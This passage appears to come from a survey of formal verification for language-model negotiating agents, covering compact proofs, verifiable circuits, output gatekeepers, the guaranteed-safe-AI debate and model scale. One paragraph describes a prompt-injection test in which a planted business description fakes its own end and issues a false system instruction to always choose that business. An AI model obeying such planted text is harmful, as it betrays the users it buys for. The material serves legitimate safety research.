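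A negotiation usually takes several turns, and the guarantees for single turns multiply, as the confidence levels of independent smoothing certificates do. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that stays safe in each turn with at least 95% probability. Over twenty turns, the guarantee falls to 36%. Keeping it at 90% over ten turns would require about 99% for each turn. The paper obtains better figures by making assumptions about how conversations develop, but its formal guarantee covers only changes of a few characters to given messages. Multiplying also requires the single-turn figure to hold in every state that the conversation could reach, and BEAVER proves it for only one state.

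The seller could run BEAVER on each message as it arrives, which would take a few minutes per reply. At that point, a filter outside the model is more useful, because it can check the actual reply and hold it back if it fails. Wadhwa and colleagues developed BEAVER with open-weight models in mind, because anyone who downloads such a model can remove its filters. A seller who runs the agent on its own servers can keep the filter in place.

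## Proofs about simplified models and small parts of an agent

A filter on outgoing offers is easy to verify because it is small. Researchers have tried to shrink the rest of the problem too, either by using an explanation of how a network works to shorten a proof about it, or by replacing all or part of the network with something simpler.

### Proofs guided by an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this kind of analysis to shorten proofs about model performance. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head, about 8,300 parameters, and no feed-forward part or layer normalisation. On average, the networks gave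 the right answer on 99.92% of inputs.

Running a network on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, establishes its exact accuracy. This was feasible only for inputs of up to four numbers. The alternative is to use what the network has learned. The attention head gives most of its weight to the largest number and copies that number to the output. Each increase of 1 in a number raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight by 3.4. In the list 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 receives about 53% of the attention.

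Because attention computes a weighted average, the effect of several small numbers lies between the effects they would have one at a time. To prove that a network answers 50 for the list 5, 20, 50, 12, we only need to check simpler lists made from the same numbers, such as 5, 5, 50, 12 and 20, 20, 50, 12. Each simpler list has at most three different numbers, however long the original is. Doubling the length from four to eight would square the number of possible inputs but only quadruple the work of this proof.

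Even shorter proofs take the worst case over all numbers well below the largest. The table gives the approximate number of arithmetic operations for each kind of proof and the average accuracy it guarantees.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also take the worst case over small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
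| The same, bounding related terms separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The proof in the last row bounds each term of a sum separately, even though the terms depend on the same number, so it loses precision in the same way interval bounds do. The proof in the row above it moves the shared part into one term, which avoids much of the loss with almost no extra computation.

Unlike a certificate for a ball around one sentence, these guarantees cover the whole input set, but they only bound average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3% allows about 790,000 wrong answers, although the networks make only about 13,000 on average. Such a guarantee gives a seller little protection when buyers can choose the input, because a buyer could choose one that the network gets wrong.

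The method also has trouble with whatever the explanation leaves out. In these networks, the main component of the matrix that determines attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so keeping only the main component is nearly exact. But that matrix is a product of several others. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of those and assumed the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy guarantee became worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. If so, a network with dozens of layers would be much harder to verify than these one-layer networks.

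*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations, since a more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound. To prove any bound this way for a language model, researchers would first need a sufficiently detailed explanation of the model.

### Circuits that a solver can check

A narrower approach is to verify only a circuit, the part of a network that performs one task. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) begins with a decoder of about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The decoder had two tasks, choosing the right closing quotation mark and the right closing bracket, each with 128 possible inputs. It was small enough for a solver to handle the trained attention itself, and the solver proved that the circuits chose correctly on every input.

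Somani then moved to a model the size of GPT-2 small and simplified its arithmetic in three ways. Somani replaced the curved function in the feed-forward networks with LeakyReLU, which consists of two straight lines, and replaced softmax with sparsemax, which is also made of linear pieces. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, sparsemax gives weights of 1, 0 and 0, whereas softmax gives every token some weight. Somani also removed layer normalisation's division, a step that had ruined the 2020 verifier's certificates.

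Removing that division raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, by less than 1% after 5,000 steps of further training. All three changes together raised it from 23.0 to 24.7. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to make a language model easier to verify, although GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards.

Finding a small circuit inside this model was harder. The first bracket circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to select it but wrong on nine of 256 new ones. The second, selected using more prompts, was wrong on one of 256 new prompts. The third made no mistakes on 512, but it used all 144 of the model's attention heads.

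Somani therefore built a circuit for the quotation task instead of looking for one. In selected heads, a fixed program replaced the learned attention and computed what to attend to from the tokens' identities and positions. This removed the products of queries and keys. Somani then adjusted only the parameters that carry information through those heads. The final circuit runs from the embeddings through the first feed-forward network and one program head to the output.

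On a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, the circuit provably prefers the right quotation mark to the wrong one every time. The proof also allows each coordinate of the circuit's final internal vector to change by up to ε = 0.01. Only a linear step remains after that vector, so the answer is safe exactly when

lead > ε × D,

where the lead is the right mark's score minus the wrong one's, and D is the sum of the absolute differences between the two marks' output weights. With a lead of 3 and D = 200, for example, changes of up to 0.015 are safe. The whole proof took 67 seconds.

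Somani acknowledges that running the circuit would have been enough to check the prompts themselves. The solver extends the guarantee to the region around each final vector, but a buyer who types text cannot reach that region directly. The guarantee does not cover inputs outside the list, and the solver found one on which the circuit fails.

The rest of the model also matters. Before replacing two attention heads with the programs, Somani switched the heads off, and the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it had another route to the answer. A seller who proved that one circuit respects the price threshold would still have to rule out a second route that produces low offers.

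When a circuit was too hard to encode, Somani trained a small ReLU network, called a surrogate, to imitate it and used a solver to compare a proposed program with the surrogate. The solver proved that a program for counting brackets always agreed with its surrogate. A program for quotation marks had matched every example used to choose it, but the solver found a three-token input on which it was wrong. These proofs apply to the original circuit only on inputs where someone has checked that it agrees with the surrogate.

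### Replacing the whole network

If a short program can do the whole task, verifying a transformer may be unnecessary. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) learn programs in C-RASP, the counting language for which verification is undecidable in general. A C-RASP program for balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets and checks that the closing count never exceeds the opening count and equals it at the end. A seller could state a bargaining rule the same way, for example that the agent never makes more concessions than the buyer has made.

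They translate each program into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems, and pass it to an existing model checker, Kind 2. The checker can compare two programs on texts of every length. If the programs differ, it returns a text that shows the difference, and the search for a better program uses that text as a new example.

On balanced brackets, learning from examples alone produced a program that was correct on 99.5% of test strings. With the checker and a reference program, the search found a program provably equivalent to the reference in 21 rounds and about 70 seconds. The search succeeded on 15 of 18 such tasks within the time limits. When the reference specified only part of the behaviour and labelled examples had to supply the rest, it succeeded on 11.

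The proofs are exact and cover texts of unlimited length, but they establish nothing about a trained transformer, because the search doesn't involve one. The tasks are simple patterns of symbols, very different from anything a buyer might write.

Agarwal and colleagues convert a one-layer decoder transformer into a weighted automaton, which has a fixed number of states and updates their weights by a linear rule after each token. The conversion uses a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, up to a length limit. Each entry is the network's output on the combined text. If every row is a linear combination of the same r rows, an automaton with r states reproduces the network's output exactly for texts within the length limit. Otherwise, the conversion keeps the r strongest components and discards the rest.

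Any proof about the automaton must therefore allow for the error from the discarded part. Suppose the automaton's price is provably at least 60.40 for every text within the length limit. If the conversion error is at most 0.25, the network's price is at least 60.15, which meets the threshold. If the error could be 0.50, the guaranteed minimum is 59.90 and the proof fails, even though the network may still be safe. Beyond the length limit, the theorem relies on long texts being improbable, which does not protect against a buyer who writes one on purpose.

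The problem is worse when the automaton represents the probabilities of whole replies. If the absolute differences between its probabilities and the model's add up to 0.002, the probability of any event can differ by up to 0.001. Even if the automaton provably never offers below 60, the model might do so as often as once in 1,000 replies, so the proof cannot establish a limit of one in a million.

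The table also grows exponentially with the length limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of two tokens, it would have about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether a model is close to a given automaton, using only samples of the model's output. The number of samples needed grows almost as fast as the number of possible texts. They have not applied either method to a real transformer.

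### The threshold in ordinary code

The threshold itself needs none of this if the agent submits its offers through a form. A program can hold the rule

if price_in_cents ≥ 6000, send the offer; otherwise, reject it.

The only instruction that sends an offer runs after the comparison succeeds, so every offer sent is at least 60. The proof does not depend on the model, so it holds for conversations of any length and models of any size, including a model that a buyer has manipulated into proposing 5.

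Even a program this short has to get the details right. Many programming languages represent the result of a failed calculation by a special value called "not a number", and a comparison such as "below 60" is always false for that value. The rule above blocks it, but "reject if the price is below 60, otherwise send" would let it through. The program also has to account for the currency and whether the price is for one item or two, and subtract any discount that the form allows. Each of these adds a line or two to the program and to the proof.

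Constrained decoding enforces the rule while the model generates the offer. Before each token, the software sets to zero the probability of every token that cannot lead to a permitted offer. Suppose prices have two or three digits and each digit is one token. The model may start with 5, because 500 to 599 are permitted prices. After "58", the software blocks the end marker because 58 is not a permitted price, so the model has to add another digit. The software needs to track only the digits so far, which leaves few enough cases to check them all.

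The guarantee also ensures little about the quality of the offer. A model that was about to offer 58 may now offer 580, which respects the threshold but probably ends the negotiation. Rejecting the finished offer and asking for a new one avoids that particular mistake but requires another run.

Neither method covers what the agent writes outside the form, where it could promise a rebate or reveal that its minimum is 60, after which a sensible buyer would offer no more than that. The seller could make every message checkable by limiting the agent to prepared sentences with blanks for the price and the delivery date, but the agent could then no longer answer an unexpected question or argue for its price in its own words.

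The check is also separate from the model, so the seller can change or remove it. A buyer who only exchanges messages cannot see whether it is running. A buyer who has a copy of the weights may find that the model would accept 55, but cannot tell from the weights that the seller's software blocks such a deal. For the threshold to influence that buyer, the seller has to prove both that the check works and that it is in place.

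### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this approach from prices to the safety of powerful AI systems. They would combine a specification of acceptable effects, a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. A price floor needs no world model because it concerns only what the agent sends, but a guarantee that the seller never loses money on a sale would need one that covers costs, returns and exchange rates.

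Dalrymple and colleagues accept that some properties are very hard to formalise, such as a chatbot never giving harmful advice. They suggest that a specification for a whole system can be easier to write than one for its parts. For a self-driving car, engineers can define a safe distance more easily than correct recognition of every object on the road. They also suggest replacing neural networks, or important modules of them, with ordinary verified software, and expect AI to write much of that software and its proofs.

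In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that even a few billion parameters are far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Hatfield-Dodds adds that using a world model only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches the world.

The objection about parameters has held up so far for proofs over sets of inputs. Sound bounds exist for models with 70 billion parameters, but they come from running the model on one prompt. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, agrees that bounding the behaviour of large transformers through their weights is unlikely to be practical. In a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (2025), he instead proposes "gatekeepers" between an AI system and the world. The system would have to submit a proof with each proposed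 action, and the gatekeeper would check it before allowing the action. The price check is a gatekeeper simple enough to need no proof from the model.

In the disagreement about world models, Ammann replies that a model can support a guarantee without being exact, as long as it never excludes something that can happen. This is a relaxation of the world instead of a network. For example, a seller who knows only that shipping will cost at most 8 can still prove that a price of 68 leaves at least 60 after shipping.

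Hatfield-Dodds responded that it was "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind were feasible, and said the programme was vaporware until somebody demonstrated it. Another commenter thought this unfair because the proposal was less than a year old. A third asked how anyone could construct such a model of human psychology, which is difficult in the case of a negotiation. A model in which the buyer may send any message is sound and is enough to prove a price floor, but it is too permissive to prove anything about whether a buyer will misunderstand a promise or give in to pressure. A more informative model would have to exclude some human reactions, and might exclude ones that do occur.

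The two sides disagree less about conversation than their tone suggests. Ammann does not think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be specified formally, and recommends it for systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. Verified gatekeepers could therefore control what a negotiating agent signs, but supporters of the approach do not expect it to certify everything the agent says.

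The largest test of these ideas, a programme called Safeguarded AI, has since changed direction. Dalrymple started the programme, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds it. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency dropped a plan to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving faster than expected. It spent the money instead on tools that AI systems can use to write and check proofs. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids. Like the price check, a firewall applies precise rules at the boundary of a system too complicated to verify as a whole.

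In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann also judged that timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers had become less likely, and made cybersecurity the programme's initial focus. Better AI provers should make verified software much cheaper to produce, including programs that check whole contracts and not only prices. People will still have to decide what a contract check should forbid, and the worst-case results about transformers also apply to the provers.

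Ammann lists another open problem that matters directly to the buyer. Someone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system they are dealing with. Cryptographic proofs can establish a fact without revealing the secrets behind it, and some processors can attest which program they are running. Ammann considers both lines of work relevant but says they need further development before verified systems of this scale can rely on them.

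## How large deployed negotiating agents are, and how the gap measures

Companies already let software negotiate real contracts. The best-documented example is Pactum, whose agents bargain with suppliers on behalf of large buyers. Pactum says more than 50 companies run $55 billion of spending through its system, and one of them, Honeywell, has used it for more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations. According to company figures in Procurement Magazine (2025), the fastest deal took 87 seconds and the largest was worth $140.5 million.

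Pactum's account of this work names no model, so an outsider can't tell how large a network a proof would have to cover. The agents may not have started out as language models. Fortune (2021) reported on their work for Walmart that April, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* describes Walmart's current agents as language-model agents.

Firms differ in how much they let negotiating agents decide. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's logistics research centre (CTL), reports that a human expert at the shipping company Maersk approves each final agreement. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used semi-autonomous systems for maintenance contracts. Walmart's system settles replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought goods within limits, without human approval. Pactum says that the customer's team sets the limits and approvals, and that people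 handle exceptions. Any assurance these firms have about prices therefore comes mainly from controls around the agent. Pactum's published results cover savings, speed and supplier satisfaction, but not how often a limit had to stop an agent.

Most of these agents buy, so their bargaining threshold is a maximum price rather than a minimum. Some agents sell, such as FishBargain, which haggles for individual sellers on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace.

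### Experiments with named models

Experiments provide more information about the models. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the closest to a deployment, because people handed over real goods afterwards. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and Anthropic used each person's answers to write a system prompt for their agent. The agents then traded on the office messaging system for a week without consulting anyone, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran the same market three more times without exchanging the goods. In two of the four runs, it randomly assigned some people agents that used the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

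One buyer's agent looking for a bicycle said in its first message that it had up to $100 to spend. It later paid $65 for a broken folding bike. Because the price was within budget, a price check would not have blocked the purchase, even though the agent had revealed its limit.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. They tested models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-14B. The agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. Qwen3-14B sometimes kept buying without any apparent criteria. A check on each price would allow all of those purchases, so a customer would also need a check on total spending.

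The largest experiment used a single small model, GPT-4o-mini. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write prompts for it and ran about 120,000 negotiations between the resulting agents, over used furniture, tenancies and job offers. A later version of the study reports 182,812 negotiations.

Four other studies recorded how often agents broke a price limit. *The Automated but Risky Game* paired nine models in every combination, over 50 products and five budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 buyers on 128 products from Amazon, four times each.

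| Study | Models | Negotiations | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Automated but Risky Game* | nine, from GPT-3.5 to o3 | 20,250 | buyers over budget: 0.36% to 11.76% |
| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | nine from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba | 9,840 | loss-making contracts: 19.2% for the weakest tier, 0.6% for the middle one, 0.0% for flagships |
| Zhang and colleagues (*TERMS-Bench*) | 13 | 23,400 | critical violations: 0% to 2.06% |
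| Liu and colleagues | 16 buyers, from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters where published | 512 per buyer | proposals over budget: 0% to 25.39% |

Violation rates aren't comparable across studies, because each study counts something different. Within a study, they also depend heavily on the chosen scenarios. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, buyers overspent only when their budgets were below the retail price, so a test without such budgets would have found no overspending. Among sellers, Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in 7.91% of cases overall, but in almost 18.5% when the buyer's budget was lowest. A buyer may be able to produce the same effect just by claiming to have little money.

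Two of the buyers Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort and DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode, never exceeded the budget in 512 negotiations each. At 95% confidence, each could still exceed it in up to about 0.6% of negotiations, and this bound applies only to sellers like the one in the test.

### The sizes of current models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading closed models, and Liu and colleagues leave the parameter column blank for GPT-5.4. Model cards for open-weight models are the best public guide to scale. The table uses Moonshot's card for *Kimi K3* and two cards from Alibaba's Qwen team.

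| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Layers | Vocabulary | Context length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 93 | 160,000 | 1,048,576 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 60 | 248,320 | 262,144 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 32 | 248,320 | 262,144 |

DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and that V4-Flash has 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. Both accept up to a million tokens.

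The larger models use only some of their parameters for each token because they are mixtures of experts. A layer holds many feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In Kimi K3, the router picks 16 of 896 experts, plus two that the model always uses.

A router creates a difficulty that the small verified transformers don't have. Suppose the experts ranked sixteenth and seventeenth have router scores of 0.50 and 0.49. A slight change to the input can reverse their order, which replaces one network with another and makes the output jump, so a verifier has to cover both cases. If the input region left the ranking of all the experts undecided, there would be about 7 × 10³³ possible choices of 16 experts for each token in each layer with a router. A very small region would leave far fewer.

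In 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers, and in three quarters of the layers in both Qwen models, attention uses a fixed-size memory that is updated after each token, instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. Bounds for softmax don't apply to this update. It multiplies the old memory by quantities that depend on the input, so a verifier's errors could build up along the text as well as through the layers.

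### The gap on four scales

The next table compares these models with transformers for which verifiers have proved properties over a region of inputs. The image transformers come from the annual verification competition.

| Scale | Verified over a region of inputs | Language models that can negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | up to 76,000 for image transformers in which every pixel varies; about 9.4 million for sentence classifiers in which one word varies | 0.5 billion to 1 trillion in bargaining experiments; 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3 |
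| Depth | 2 or 3 layers for the image transformers; up to 12 for sentence classifiers, with tiny certified radii | 32 to 93 layers for the models in the previous table |
| Input length | at most 49 tokens | perhaps a few thousand in a short negotiation; up to about a million allowed |
| Inputs covered | small changes to one picture or one sentence | any text that the other side sends |

The largest open-weight model in these bargaining experiments, Kimi-K2-Thinking, has one trillion parameters. That is about 13 million times as many as the larger image transformer has and about 100,000 times as many as the sentence classifiers have, but the classifiers' certificates cover changes to only one word.

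The factor of 13 million overstates the gap in some respects. Many parameters belong to linear maps, which are easy to bound however large they are. In Qwen3.5-4B, the embedding table alone has 248,320 rows of 2,560 numbers, or about 636 million parameters, but when the input is a known token, the network only looks up that token's row. A mixture-of-experts model does not use most of its parameters for a given token, and Kimi K3 uses under 4% of them.

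Comparing context lengths also overstates the gap. A million-token context is 20,000 times as long as the longest input in the verified column, but a negotiation rarely needs that much. A conversation of 24 turns, at 80 tokens each, has fewer than 2,000 tokens, and the instructions and product description might double that.

The 13-million-fold difference in parameter count understates the gap, because verifiers do not yet work reliably even on transformers with 76,000 parameters. In the 2025 competition, the best verifier left 37.5% of the images undecided.

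Those image transformers also run only once per image, whereas a seller's agent that writes 12 turns of 80 tokens runs its network 960 times. The ratio of parameter counts doesn't reflect this difference, because every run uses the same weights.

It also doesn't account for the set of inputs. If the model were reduced to 76,000 parameters, a buyer could still send it any of the same messages.

BEAVER computes sound probability bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters, within a factor of 15 of Kimi-K2-Thinking's size. But each bound holds for only one prompt, so these results barely narrow the gap in the range of inputs covered.

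### The agent around the model

In the statement "for all x in X, ψ(f(x))", f should be everything that turns a buyer's message into the seller's reply, which in a deployed agent means the weights and the software and settings around them. Even a complete proof about the weights would not verify the agent unless it held for all possible software and settings.

**System prompts.** All 253 entrants in the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues used the same weights, but their prompts changed the agents' behaviour enough to decide the prizes. Prompts that emphasised warmth led to more deals, but on worse terms. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the agents' prompts stated how much each side lost through delay. These patience settings accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced in how the two sides split the gains. In Project Deal, however, Anthropic found that telling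 an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to its prices.

The threshold may be in the prompt. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) tested a language-model broker that hires lorries. For each load, software wrote a minimum rate, a maximum rate and a target into the broker's instructions. A proof for a maximum of $2,000 would not cover a maximum of $2,100, because the input text would be different. A general proof would have to treat the limit as another variable and show that the agent stays within the limit, whatever its value.

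Agents in Magentic Marketplace can search for businesses, exchange messages, propose orders and make payments. The search results contain descriptions that the businesses wrote, and Bansal and colleagues planted hostile ones as a test. One pretended that the description had ended, then gave a false system instruction to choose that business every time. This is prompt injection, text that the model is meant to read as information but may follow as a command. X therefore has to include every document the agent might retrieve, as well as its counterpart's messages.

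**Memory.** Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers, and according to its model card, the software must pass that reasoning back to the model in later turns. The input at turn 10 therefore includes hidden text that neither the buyer nor the seller wrote. In one web-search benchmark, Moonshot also compacted the conversation when it reached 300,000 tokens. If compaction changed "we agreed on 60 before tax" to "we agreed on 60", the model could respond correctly to the shorter text and still break the agreement.

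Sampling temperature can determine whether an agent breaks its threshold about once in a hundred offers or almost never. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model writes "62" with 99% probability and "58", which is below its threshold, with 1%. Sampling at temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. At the temperature of 0.2 that Vaccaro and colleagues used, the odds of the low offer fall from 1/99 to 1/99⁵, or about one in 10 billion. Moonshot tested Kimi K3 at a temperature of 1. For some tasks it sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, but for others it allowed every token, and a proof that relies on the 95% cutoff fails when every token is allowed.

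**Quantisation.** To save memory, providers store numbers with fewer bits. Kimi K3 uses four bits per weight, with a shared scale for each small group of weights. Before scaling, a weight can take only values such as 2, 3 or 4, so 2.4 becomes 2. Moonshot trained the model with this rounding, so a proof should be about the rounded network. The values that pass between layers are also rounded, to eight bits, so a sound verifier has to widen its bounds at every step to cover the rounding error. A host that runs the model at a different precision computes a different function.

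**Updates.** DeepSeek released V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters. NVIDIA (2026) lists a version dated 13 August with 1.65 trillion parameters and an attached module that drafts several tokens ahead to speed up generation. Such drafting need not change the probabilities of the replies, but a proof about the earlier file would not cover any weights that did change. With open weights, a buyer could compare a fingerprint of the file with the one in the proof. A seller who uses Moonshot's own service selects the model by the name "kimi-k3", which doesn't identify a particular file, so the provider could replace the weights without the seller noticing.

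Some of these gaps are easy to close in theory. The seller can specify the exact prompt, temperature and weights in the statement to be proved. Each choice narrows the statement, and the seller then needs a way to show the buyer that the running agent matches it. The seller can't specify retrieved documents or the buyer's words in this way.

### Would a smaller negotiator do?

The gap in parameters would shrink if a small model could bargain well enough, but most comparisons of models not trained to bargain favour the larger ones. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, six versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters bargained, and the larger ones generally got better prices as both buyers and sellers. Weaker models selling to DeepSeek-R1 earned 7% to 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 did when selling to itself, while weaker models overpaid by only 1% to 2% as buyers.

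In Project Deal, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average, and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, stronger models created more total value, but a model's provider was a better predictor of who captured that value than its general strength. Alibaba's flagship was the weakest seller against flagships from other companies and kept only 27% of the gains.

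Training specifically for bargaining can matter more than size. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen3 buyer with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. Its reward was the share it won of the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's budget. If the cost was 40 and the budget 60, a price of 45 earned 15/20 = 0.75. Proposing a price over the budget ended the negotiation with a reward of −1.

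The trained buyer averaged 0.77, compared with 0.01 before training, 0.40 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort and 0.34 for Kimi-K2-Thinking. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, which it had not faced in training, it averaged 0.41, while GPT-5.4 as buyer averaged 0.18. One drawback of the trained buyer's tough bargaining was fewer agreements, 75% compared with 91%.

Training also cut the rate of proposals over budget from 10.35% to 0.10%, and GPT-5.4's rate was lower still. But 0.10% is far too high to guarantee that an agent will never exceed its budget. When Liu and colleagues needed certainty that a limit would hold, they enforced it with software instead of relying on the model. The software intercepted any reply in which the seller went below its cost, so that the buyer couldn't learn to exploit such mistakes.

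In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained still smaller sellers, using four Gemma 4 models with 2.3 to 31 billion effective parameters. They tested each version in 1,152 negotiations over contracts with seven to ten terms. The buyers were Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, neither of which was used in training. A seller's score was its share of the best result it could have obtained, or −0.3 if there was no deal.

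| Seller | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 4.5 billion, trained | 0.518 |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion, untrained | 0.525 |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion, trained | 0.601 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.515 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.504 |

The trained 4.5-billion-parameter model scored about as well as the two frontier models and fits on one graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. The trained 12-billion-parameter model clearly outscored both frontier models, but it had already matched them before training. These scores come from one training run per version. On used-car sales, which the training did not include, only two of the eight gains over the untrained models were statistically distinguishable from zero, so a specialized model may lose some of its advantage in kinds of negotiation it was not trained on.

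The scoring is also a poor fit for a seller with a price floor. A deal at the worst possible terms earned 0 and no deal earned −0.3, so training rewarded the sellers for accepting any agreement over walking away. Building a seller with a price floor would require changing that reward or keeping the floor outside the model. A model also doesn't automatically keep its structured offer separate from the prose the buyer reads. One version of the 2.3-billion-parameter model, trained with a much higher learning rate, leaked pieces of the offer into that prose in 91.6% of its turns.

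A model with 4.5 billion parameters is still very large for verification, with about 59,000 times as many parameters as the competition's larger image transformer and nearly 500 times as many as the largest sentence classifiers in the comparison. Qwen3.5-4B, a model of similar size, has 32 layers. If the certified radius for one word shrank with depth at the slowest rate measured on sentence classifiers, it would be about 0.00015 after 32 layers, thousands of times smaller than the distance to another word that changes the answer. Memory would also run out, because branch and bound would need about 60 terabytes per processor at the ratio measured on an image transformer.

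Using a smaller, specialized model therefore helps more with cost and privacy than with proofs, unless its task is also smaller. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier system by Xia and colleagues in which an ordinary program calculates each offer and the language model only puts it into words. Tabacof and Joglekar note that negotiating systems built before today's language models often separated strategy from wording similarly. With this separation, the part that sets prices could be a short program, or a network with few enough numerical inputs for existing verifiers to handle.

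The language model in such a system still has to read the buyer's messages. If a buyer offers "fifty-eight" and the model sends 68 to a pricing program proved never to accept less than 60, the program will accept, and the two sides will disagree about what they have signed. The seller can prevent this by having the buyer confirm the price as a number before the deal becomes binding.
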